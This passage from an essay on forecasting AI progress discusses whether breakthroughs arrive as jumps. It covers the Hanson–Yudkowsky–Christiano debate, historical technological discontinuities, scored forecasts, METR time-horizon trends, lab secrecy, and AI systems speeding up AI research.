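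One of Hanson's examples was Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who set out in the 1960s to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the computer mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones accumulate from a large community of builders and users.

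Hanson summarized a live 2011 debate in *Debating Yudkowsky*. He saw the main question as how "chunky" the undiscovered insights about thinking in general are. He expected powerful insights to be rare, because research on innovation finds most of the value in many small improvements, and because older AI researchers had told him that new architectures were nearly always rearrangements of old ones. He also thought most AI successes came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computation. AlexNet, which appeared in 2012, fits that last claim very well.

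Hanson was much less successful at predicting speed. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records his view that AI was probably at least a century away, and that progress was unlikely to be lumpy enough for it to arrive without much warning. A century now looks far too long, but this doesn't refute his view of lumpiness, because many small advances can also come quickly.

Yudkowsky thought that a better architecture could matter much more. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), he took DeepMind's Go program as evidence that improving and simplifying an architecture can produce very fast gains, even without self-improvement. AlphaGo Zero used one neural network where its predecessor had used two, and it learned without human games or the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries. It reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself. Within two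 years, Go programs had gone from being nowhere near beating a professional to being far better than any human.

Hanson replied that one big advance is weak evidence of how large advances usually are, just as one big earthquake is weak evidence of what earthquakes are like in general. Go is also a much narrower task than running an economy. AlphaGo Zero used residual networks, which came from image recognition. If it was a jump, it was built largely from ideas that machine learning researchers already had.

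Yudkowsky has not claimed that another large insight is necessary. *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, a page on the website for a 2025 book he co-wrote, leaves open whether AI needs more insights like those behind AlexNet or whether current systems will simply cross some threshold. It also says that nobody knows how long any remaining obstacles will take to overcome.

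Unlike Hanson, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, bases his disagreement with Yudkowsky on performance rather than the number of insights. He expects performance to improve fairly continuously and predictably. In 2018 he argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will have built a slightly worse one that is already valuable enough to change the world. As a test, he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period, growing about 19% a year, before it first doubled in a single year. He also attributed much of the rapid progress in Go to a large company team replacing lone programmers, so a forecaster who had tracked spending would have been less surprised.

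Yudkowsky answered that an early version with most of the right ideas need not have most of the effect. One of his examples was a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, the reaction dies out, with less than a ten-thousandth of it left after 10,000 generations. At 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold over the same period. The two designs are almost identical, and someone who measured only the output would have little warning of the difference.

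In the best available breakdown of language-model progress, two changes account for most of the estimated gain from better methods. This is closer to Yudkowsky's picture of a few large insights than to Hanson's view. But the benefits grew as developers added compute, so performance improved along fairly smooth curves, as Christiano would expect.

None of the three positions depends on whether an insight comes from outside the field. Hanson even regards varied origins as normal, since he thinks innovations generally come from diverse users and builders. Christiano's argument leaves some room for surprises from outside, though, because it assumes that many people are already working hard to improve the technology. He accepts that rapid progress is easier on things few people have spent money on, and an idea that machine learning researchers have ignored fits that description. But such an idea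 would start far behind the methods they have been funding, and would have to catch up before it could improve on the best available results.

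## Did past advances arrive as jumps, and did forecasters foresee them?

If outside advances make AI progress harder to forecast, history should contain jumps that came from outside a field and forecasts that failed because of them. The research group AI Impacts has searched the history of technology for jumps, and several AI forecasters have published reviews of their own mistakes.

### Measuring a jump in years

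*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes a search of 37 technological trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. The search was for discontinuities, advances that arrived at least ten years earlier than the past trend implied. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) explains the calculation. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. A new development then takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five of those years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

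Ten events put a measure of progress more than a century ahead of its previous trend. Grace calls these jumps robust discontinuities because they fell clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. The events were the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, Germany's long-range Paris Gun of the First World War, the first intercontinental missile, and a superconductor discovered in 1987. Five more events produced robust discontinuities of 10 to 100 years. Another 48 departed from trends that were too noisy or short for the departure to mean much.

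About 32% of the trends had at least one large robust discontinuity, and these discontinuities occurred about once per thousand years of trend data. AI Impacts chose trends that it expected to contain jumps, so it treats these figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. Even at that rate, someone who followed one trend for ten years would have only about a 1% chance of seeing a large jump, but would expect to see one if they followed 100 unrelated trends over the same period. A few dramatic examples therefore don't show that jumps are common.

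Measuring jumps in years of progress at the previous rate also makes them rare in a fast-moving field. If a technology improves by 1% a year, a sudden doubling is a 70-year jump. If training efficiency triples every year, a ten-year jump requires a sudden 59,049-fold improvement (3^10). A sudden tenfold gain would be a jump of only about two years, too small for AI Impacts to count, but it would still make a one-year forecast badly wrong.

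### Nuclear weapons and missiles

In five of the ten large cases, a different kind of technology overtook an older one. Telegraph cables and an aircraft overtook ships, a missile overtook aircraft, and nuclear bombs overtook chemical explosives. The other five were mostly larger or better versions of something familiar. This classification is rough, but it somewhat supports the idea that outside technologies cause jumps. The result also depends on how the team defined its trends. A trend for crossing the Atlantic is open to any technology, including aircraft, which a trend for the speed of ships would have excluded.

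Nuclear weapons are the best example of a jump with an outside origin. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives by weight had risen from about half that of TNT to twice that, doubling roughly every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. That is 11 more doublings, or about 5,600 years of progress at the earlier rate using these round numbers. AI Impacts estimates the jump at about 7,000 years. The weapons relied on fission, which physicists discovered only in 1938, and trends in chemical explosives gave no sign of it.

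Other causes contributed to the jump too. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. A chain reaction also needs a minimum mass of material, so engineers could not start with a tiny bomb and improve it gradually. Grace adds that by the time people understood such weapons were possible, they were already worth developing on a huge scale. Diffusion models, by contrast, began well behind their rivals. Whether nuclear weapons were a jump also depends on the measure, because they were not clearly cheaper than conventional explosives for the same effect.

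The 1987 superconductor was a similar surprise that came from inside its field. Superconductors conduct electricity without resistance when they are cold enough, and physicists thought the accepted theory ruled this out above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature. The next year a related ceramic passed 90 kelvin, 140 years ahead of the trend.

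The intercontinental missile was a large jump that a forecaster could have predicted. Until 1957, aircraft were the fastest way to carry a weapon across the Atlantic. Rockets were improving faster than aircraft but could not yet reach the other side, so they did not appear in the record at all. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so its range determines its speed. Ignoring the air and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at the most efficient angle covers a distance R at an average ground speed of

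√(gR/2)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The shortest crossing is about 1,600 miles, which gives roughly 7,000 knots. The fastest aircraft in AI Impacts' record managed 288. The first rocket to get across therefore had to break the record by a huge margin, and the Soviet R-7 put the trend about 500 years ahead. Grace argues that someone watching both trends could have seen this coming.

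A forecaster can apply the same method to AI by tracking approaches that still perform worse than the leading ones. But an approach that starts late does not always produce a jump. Diffusion models, for example, overtook adversarial networks by only a narrow margin. A rocket that falls slightly short of the coast fails to cross the ocean, but a slightly worse image generator still produces an image that can be scored.

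### AlexNet and chess programs

Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither had a discontinuity of ten years or more. AlexNet was a few years ahead of the earlier trend in the ImageNet contest, but that trend was based on only two years of results. The chess record is more informative because it is longer. The best program's rating rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that Grace called a 2008 rating four years ahead of the trend "eye-catching".

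Jumps were most common in trends for a single feature of a product, such as the size of ships. Those trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting the less certain ones, compared with 0.7 for other trends. If AI is similar, scores on individual benchmarks will jump more often than broad measures of capability.

Discontinuities also tended to accompany changes in the rate of progress. Of the 15 trends with a sharp change of rate, 14 had at least one that coincided with a discontinuity. Forecasters who fail to foresee a jump may therefore also misjudge the progress after it if they assume the old rate will resume.

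### Six forecasts and their errors

Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021) is one of the best-known successes in AI forecasting. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) writes that Kokotajlo correctly predicted that text predictors would become chatbots, then write notes to themselves as they reasoned, then act as agents. Kokotajlo also gave a good estimate of the computation used in the largest training run of 2024, but his political and cultural forecasts mostly failed. Nardo thinks forecasters like Kokotajlo got the technology right largely because they took trends on logarithmic scales seriously, even when the resulting predictions sounded like science fiction.

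Most of the more recent numerical forecasts were too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored his own forecasts and those of other groups. In August 2025 he predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of hard math problems, would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% in September 2026. Most other forecasters had expected even less.

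Todd gives two reasons for his early errors. AI had been improving faster since 2024, but he was unsure this would last, so he often forecast a rate about halfway between the old one and the new one. He also misread how scores grow. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months and keeps doubling at that pace, it will reach 32% two years after it was at 2%, but someone who expects two more points every six months will predict 10%.

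Much of the faster progress probably came from training models to reason, an advance from inside machine learning. Epoch AI found the clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

The largest error concerned unsolved problems in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years early, and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. Todd himself had given a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027. He had expected a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights, so his error was to underestimate how far existing methods would reach rather than to miss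 a method arriving from elsewhere.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined the AI evaluation organisation METR, forecast the length of software tasks, measured by how long they take people, that AI would complete half the time by the end of the year. Her median guess was 24 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the best model then managed tasks of about five hours, and that this length had been doubling slightly less than twice a year. That trend implied a little under 20 hours, and she guessed higher because recent progress looked faster. In February a new model reached about 12 hours, and by March she expected more than 100 by the end of the year. But METR's November figure is up to 27 hours, close to her original guess. The comparison is loose because METR had changed its tasks, which suggests that much of the difficulty in forecasting came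 from how the question was defined.

Some forecasters had considered a jump that did not happen. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonable arguments that a large increase in reinforcement learning would let models complete eight-hour tasks by August 2025. Laboratories did greatly increase reinforcement learning, and progress was about 50% faster than the historical rate, but there were no very large jumps.

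### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, has erred in both directions. It published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

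Then the group moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) focused on when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because coding agents had improved faster than expected. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed.

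Less than three months later, the group's forecasts changed sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, the member who expected it soonest, had previously given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The main new evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which on a logarithmic scale is a speedup of 2^0.8, or about 1.7 times. Even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress that much by November.

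The group had already modelled the effect and was surprised by its size, so an import did not cause the surprise. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that more computing power for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration. He also points out that METR studied only the automation of AI research, which leaves open whether the resulting systems could do all other expert work. METR says much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and Halstead's group changed its forecast within days, and it is too early to say whether the change was right.

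| Forecast | Direction of the error | Most likely source |
|---|---|---|
| *What 2026 Looks Like* | Mostly right on technology | None needed |
| FrontierMath scores | Too slow | Inside idea, and a misread trend |
| Unsolved mathematics | Far too slow | How far inside methods would reach |
| Length of software tasks in 2026 | Unclear | A measure that changed |
| Possible jump in 2025 | Too fast | Inside idea that gave a smaller gain |
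| AI Futures Project's model | Too slow, after a scenario that was too fast | AI's own help with research, perhaps with more compute |

None of these errors has a new outside idea as its most likely source. This is fairly good evidence about recent forecasts of language models, but it rests on only six cases over about five years. A similar table for image recognition forecasts made in 2010 might look different, because cheap graphics processors would be part of the explanation.

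### What a steady trend can hide

The trend that Cotra and the AI Futures Project used is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defined it as the time people typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR gives models tasks of many lengths and fits a curve that falls as the tasks get longer. In a simple version, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

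1/(1 + t/h)

where h is the time horizon. A model with a horizon of one hour would succeed at half of one-hour tasks, 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months (about 110 days), or growing about tenfold a year. According to ryan_greenblatt's 2025 essay, the doubling time was about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Extrapolating from the one-hour horizon of March 2025 at the historical rate would have given a forecast of about 7.5 hours for November 2026. The best public models reached up to 27 hours, on newer and harder tasks. The gradual change in growth rate thus caused a large forecasting error without any jump.

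The growth rate of METR's time horizon is more reliable than the horizon itself. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, including tasks that no human tester completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

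Equal steps on the chart may also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the line on the chart rose steadily through both ranges, the underlying ability would be accelerating.

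An average can also hide jumps in its parts. Suppose a test covers ten skills, and each month AI systems go from 0% to 100% on one of them. The average rises by a steady ten points a month, although every skill arrived suddenly. A company that cares about only one of the skills would see no progress for months and then a jump from 0% to 100%.

Progress can also be rapid on average but slight on some kinds of work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also tested models on tasks that require judgement. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

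Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do on real research. He estimated that on 1 September the best models would have had a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, 133 times the roughly 12 minutes he estimated from OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. He probably overstates this gap, because he inferred the 26.7 hours from a general index of capability. METR's 27 hours in November was for 50% success, and a horizon at 80% has to be shorter. Todd expected about six hours at 80% by the end of 2026, which would still be 30 times Naam's 12 minutes. Some of the gap may also come from OpenAI tasks that nobody could have completed.

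### Can AI models forecast breakthroughs?

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested whether six AI models could anticipate scientific advances. They wrote questions based on 4,760 advances in eight fields, published between January 2024 and March 2026. The main results cover advances that appeared after each model's training data ended.

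| Question | Result from guessing | Results of the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Will this advance happen by a given date? | 50% correct | 45% to 53% correct |
| Which of four approaches will achieve it? | 25% correct | 43% to 79% correct |
| When will it appear? | Not applicable | Median error of 4 to 26 months, too late |

The models were much better at recognising a promising approach than at judging whether it would work in time. Always answering "no" when asked whether an approach would work in time would have scored 57%, better than any of the models. They also did worse when they had to propose an approach than when they chose one from a list. GPT-5.4, the best at choosing, scored only 3.3 out of 10 for how closely its proposals matched what the scientists had done.

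Reading more of the earlier literature helped only a little with timing. When Wu and colleagues let GPT-5.4 search for material from before its cutoff, its score for dates rose by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unrestricted search, which could find the answer, raised the score by another 0.44. Reading physics journals may likewise give forecasters little help in predicting when machine learning will next borrow an idea from physics.

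The predicted dates were late partly because the test includes only advances that have already happened. Suppose four advances will arrive after one, two, three and four years, and a forecaster who can't tell them apart predicts two and a half years for each. The forecasts are right on average, but a test held after one year would include only the first advance, for which the forecast was 18 months too late. Wu and colleagues also found that a rule that always gave the average date of the advances beat all six models, but nobody could have known that date in advance.

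People answered questions about 100 advances in AI more accurately than GPT-4o, one of the older of the six models tested, when both had the same background material. People got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, and chose the right approach 67% of the time, compared with 40%. They were told to skip any advance they recognised, but some may have remembered more than they realised. All six models are older than the best systems of late 2026, which may forecast better.

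The models dated advances in AI more accurately than those in other fields, with an average score of 0.48 compared with 0.24 for physics. But they chose the right approach behind an AI advance 53% of the time, compared with 64% for biology. Many of the AI questions concerned benchmark scores, which follow trends, so a model could estimate when a score would be reached without knowing which method would reach it.

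## Are advances from closed laboratories or AI researchers harder to see coming?

Kelley's work on flight paths was published in 1960 and the first diffusion paper in 2015, so anyone could read them. Outsiders can't do that when a company keeps an idea secret, so an advance from inside machine learning isn't always easier to forecast than one from another field. AI systems also do a growing share of the research at such companies, which could affect where new ideas come from and how much warning outsiders get.

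### What companies keep to themselves

The example with the clearest dates is training models to reason. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that the company got its first convincing results in mid-2023, but it did not announce o1 until September 2024. For about 14 months, a few people had good evidence of a major advance that no published paper described. By contrast, forecasters had seven years between the first diffusion paper and the well-known image generators. Pachocki was writing three years after OpenAI's first results, when it was easy to see which early result had mattered, so people at the time may have been less sure than he remembers.

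The secret did not last long after o1 became public. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1 and described its method. Fogelson and colleagues note that open-weight models, which anyone can download, have often matched leading closed models in less than a year. Secrecy therefore mainly shortened the warning that forecasters had.

Companies still publish a great deal. *The field factor* (Shokhand, Kaushik and Mukherjee, 2026) cites research that found industry accounts for about a quarter of scientific papers on AI. But that share doesn't show what companies leave out of their papers. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and the amount of text it learned from. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 gave neither, citing both competition and safety. When Mertens and colleagues needed these figures for large closed models, they could find only an outsider's estimates.

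Companies also hold back evidence of how fast their research is moving. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models and gave METR a fuller private version. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. A reader of the public version could reasonably have guessed 1.3. If efficiency normally triples each year, a speed-up of 1.3 would raise the annual gain to 4.2-fold, and a speed-up of 1.97 would raise it to 8.7-fold.

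METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. When METR published its wider assessment of the speed-up in November, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". So the AI Futures Project's surprise at the assessment probably came partly from facts that people at Anthropic already knew.

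Even someone with every internal document would still have had a wide range of estimates, though. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from other laboratories (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

### How much the secrets are worth

Mertens and colleagues tried to separate company-specific advantages from compute and from methods the whole field shares. They converted each model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of questions the model got right, corrected for guessing. They estimated how much of the score came from training compute, the release period and the developer.

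Multiplying compute by ten added 0.79 to the log-odds. Microsoft's models scored 1.41 higher than those of small developers at the same compute and in the same period, so Microsoft used compute about 61 times as efficiently:

10^(1.41/0.79) ≈ 61

DeepSeek's advantage of 0.28 works out to only 2.3 times. These numbers measure what was specific to a developer, whether or not it was secret. Microsoft, for example, had published papers on how it trained its small models.

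Such advantages mattered much less among the best models. The table breaks down the improvement from Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first part of the data at 30.2%, to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last part at 84.6%.

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Methods shared across the field | +0.7 |
| Company-specific advantages | +0.3 |
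| Features of the individual models | −1.3 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 |

Company-specific advantages contributed about a tenth as much as compute. This is reassuring for forecasters, because companies can hide training methods more easily than data centres. The negative row means that GPT-4.5 was less compute-efficient by OpenAI's standards than Llama 2 70B was by Meta's.

However, Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on the compute such models use while answering. Their main result therefore excludes the best example of a valuable secret. With those models included, compute was still the largest factor but explained less of the progress at the top. They also found large differences within companies. Among models from the main developers, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, even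 after allowing for the developer and the release period. A model's performance can therefore differ widely from what its developer and compute would suggest.

### Industry and distant ideas

Company involvement may also change which outside ideas a field takes up. Shokhand and her co-authors studied 11.1 million papers published between 2000 and 2014 in 1,639 scientific and technical fields. They compared industry's contribution to each field with the novelty of the field's papers. Like Jian Wang and colleagues, they judged novelty by looking for pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together.

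They measured the novelty of these pairs in two ways. Breadth is the sum of the distances between the journals in all of a paper's new pairs, and distance is the largest of those values. For instance, a paper with three new pairs at distances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 has a breadth of 1.2 and a distance of 0.5. A paper with a single new pair at 0.9 has a lower breadth, 0.9, but a greater distance.

In fields where companies published more, papers were more likely to contain a new pair and had greater breadth, but their most remote pairs were closer together. University papers accounted for much of this pattern, so the habits of company researchers don't fully explain it. Shokhand and her co-authors suggest that practical problems lead people to combine several kinds of knowledge, while commercial goals draw them away from research with no obvious use.

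If machine learning follows the same pattern, industry's growing role should bring more ideas from neighbouring fields, which forecasters can watch more easily, and fewer from remote ones. But the data end in 2014, before companies dominated work on large language models, and they cover only what researchers chose to publish. The causation may also be reversed, since companies may prefer fields where nearby ideas can be usefully combined.

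### AI systems that improve AI

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is an early example of an AI system that improved AI training. An engineer gives it a working program, marks the parts it may change, and supplies a second program that scores the results. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It takes some high-scoring programs from a database, with a few different ones for variety.
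2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt for Gemini, Google's language model.
3. Gemini proposes changes to the code.
4. The scoring program tests each new version, and promising versions go into the database.

AlphaEvolve's search works like evolution, except that the variations come from a language model rather than from chance. It found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications for Google's chips, which made that calculation 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. It also found a scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centres.

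These savings are valuable to Google, but tripling training efficiency would take about 110 separate savings of 1%. Steady small gains are also the easiest kind of progress to forecast. A search like AlphaEvolve's, which has to score many candidates using little compute on each, might have missed the transformer, whose advantage was modest in small tests.

OpenAI's agents do a wider range of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described systems that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judged which ideas to pursue, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

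OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), in November. OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

Researchers also changed which tasks they gave the agents, which could explain part of the rise. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but at only 25% of tasks that involved complex code for running models. If researchers assigned only these two kinds of task and raised the share of checks from 10% to 40%, overall success would go from 30% to 47% even if the agents didn't improve.

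METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids this problem because all participants did the same task. In this small pilot, they had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is good evidence that newer models help more with a clearly defined task, but the pilot didn't test whether they help people choose better tasks.

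The most direct evidence about who supplies the ideas comes from OpenAI's interviews with its own researchers. According to The Rundown AI, the researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped generate key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra. They also criticised the agents' research judgement, though one had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last. The interviews can't establish how much compute the insights saved, but they suggest that by late 2026 AI systems had begun to supply ideas as well as labour.

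### Wider reading or narrower research?

AI systems might bring outside ideas into machine learning sooner. Part of the reason Kalman's equations took 61 years to arrive may be that few people knew both control theory and language modelling. Today's models have trained on text from both fields. If many useful ideas from other disciplines remain unused, imports could suddenly become more frequent. If researchers had been adopting one idea a year from a backlog of 50, a forecaster would expect two more in the next two years. But if AI systems found half the backlog in that time, 25 would arrive.

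The interval between an imported method's first use and its first large effect would probably shrink less. If a method now needs two years of research and then two years of waiting for larger computers, doubling the speed of research cuts the total from four years to three, so forecasters would lose only part of their warning time.

Experiments on machine-generated ideas offer a partial test. Gu and Krenn (2026), in *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs*, built a map of 123,128 scientific concepts and linked any two that had appeared together in the title and abstract of a paper. The map has about 168 million links out of 7.6 billion possible pairs, so nearly 98% of the combinations were untried. A program can easily find a new combination, but picking one worth pursuing is hard.

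Gu and Krenn had GPT-4 propose projects that combined the work of two researchers, sometimes from very different disciplines. More than 100 research group leaders rated over 4,400 of these proposals for interest on a five-point scale. A program that used features of the map then predicted the ratings better than chance, so software can help pick out proposals that researchers will find interesting. But the group leaders didn't carry out the projects, and an interesting proposal may still be impractical.

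Gu and Krenn also cite two earlier studies of ideas for language-processing research, which is closer to the question here. In one, 79 reviewers rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than human researchers' ideas. In the other, which had 43 participants, the AI-generated ideas proved harder to carry out. The second result weakens the case for faster imports of outside ideas, because an outside idea becomes an advance only when somebody makes it work.

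The models in these studies are well behind those of late 2026, which have produced original mathematics. In October OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, many with proofs that a computer can check. Success in mathematics may not carry over fully to machine learning, because a proof checker can confirm an argument quickly, while a new training method may need an expensive run to show how well it works.

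AI may instead narrow research. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. They used one language model to identify papers that used AI, and another to place each paper in a mathematical space where similar subjects lie close together. They then compared how much of the space equal-sized samples of AI and non-AI papers covered.

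Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But as a group they covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics and engaged with one another's work 22% less. Hao and colleagues think this is because AI-assisted work concentrates on subjects with plentiful data. The average narrowing is small, but it appeared in more than 70% of over 200 subfields, so it was not caused by a few unusual ones.

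The study is weaker evidence about AI systems that do machine learning research. It leaves out computer science and mathematics, and for most of the period it covers, people used older machine learning programs as tools for projects they had chosen themselves. AI-assisted work should also favour machine learning, because it has abundant data and results that can be scored quickly and automatically. A shift towards such subjects would therefore bring more effort into the field.

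Within machine learning, the same preference could steer AI systems towards problems that are easy to score, as AlphaEvolve's were. Methods could still arrive faster from other fields, because a system can borrow from more disciplines while working on fewer problems. Capability would then rise quickly where scoring is easy, perhaps through methods from unexpected places, and more slowly elsewhere.

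Nobody can yet tell which effect is stronger. OpenAI counts completed tasks, lines of code and experiments. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimates that the share of its AI research led by Claude rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude counts as leading when it does most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Neither company's measures show which disciplines the ideas came from, or whether they came sooner than they would have without AI.

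A laboratory could find out by keeping a record of each method it adopts. It would need to include who or what proposed the method, the earlier work it drew on, the date of the first convincing result, and the compute the method saved. If rivals usually catch up within a year, the laboratory could publish each entry after a year's delay and reveal little of commercial value.
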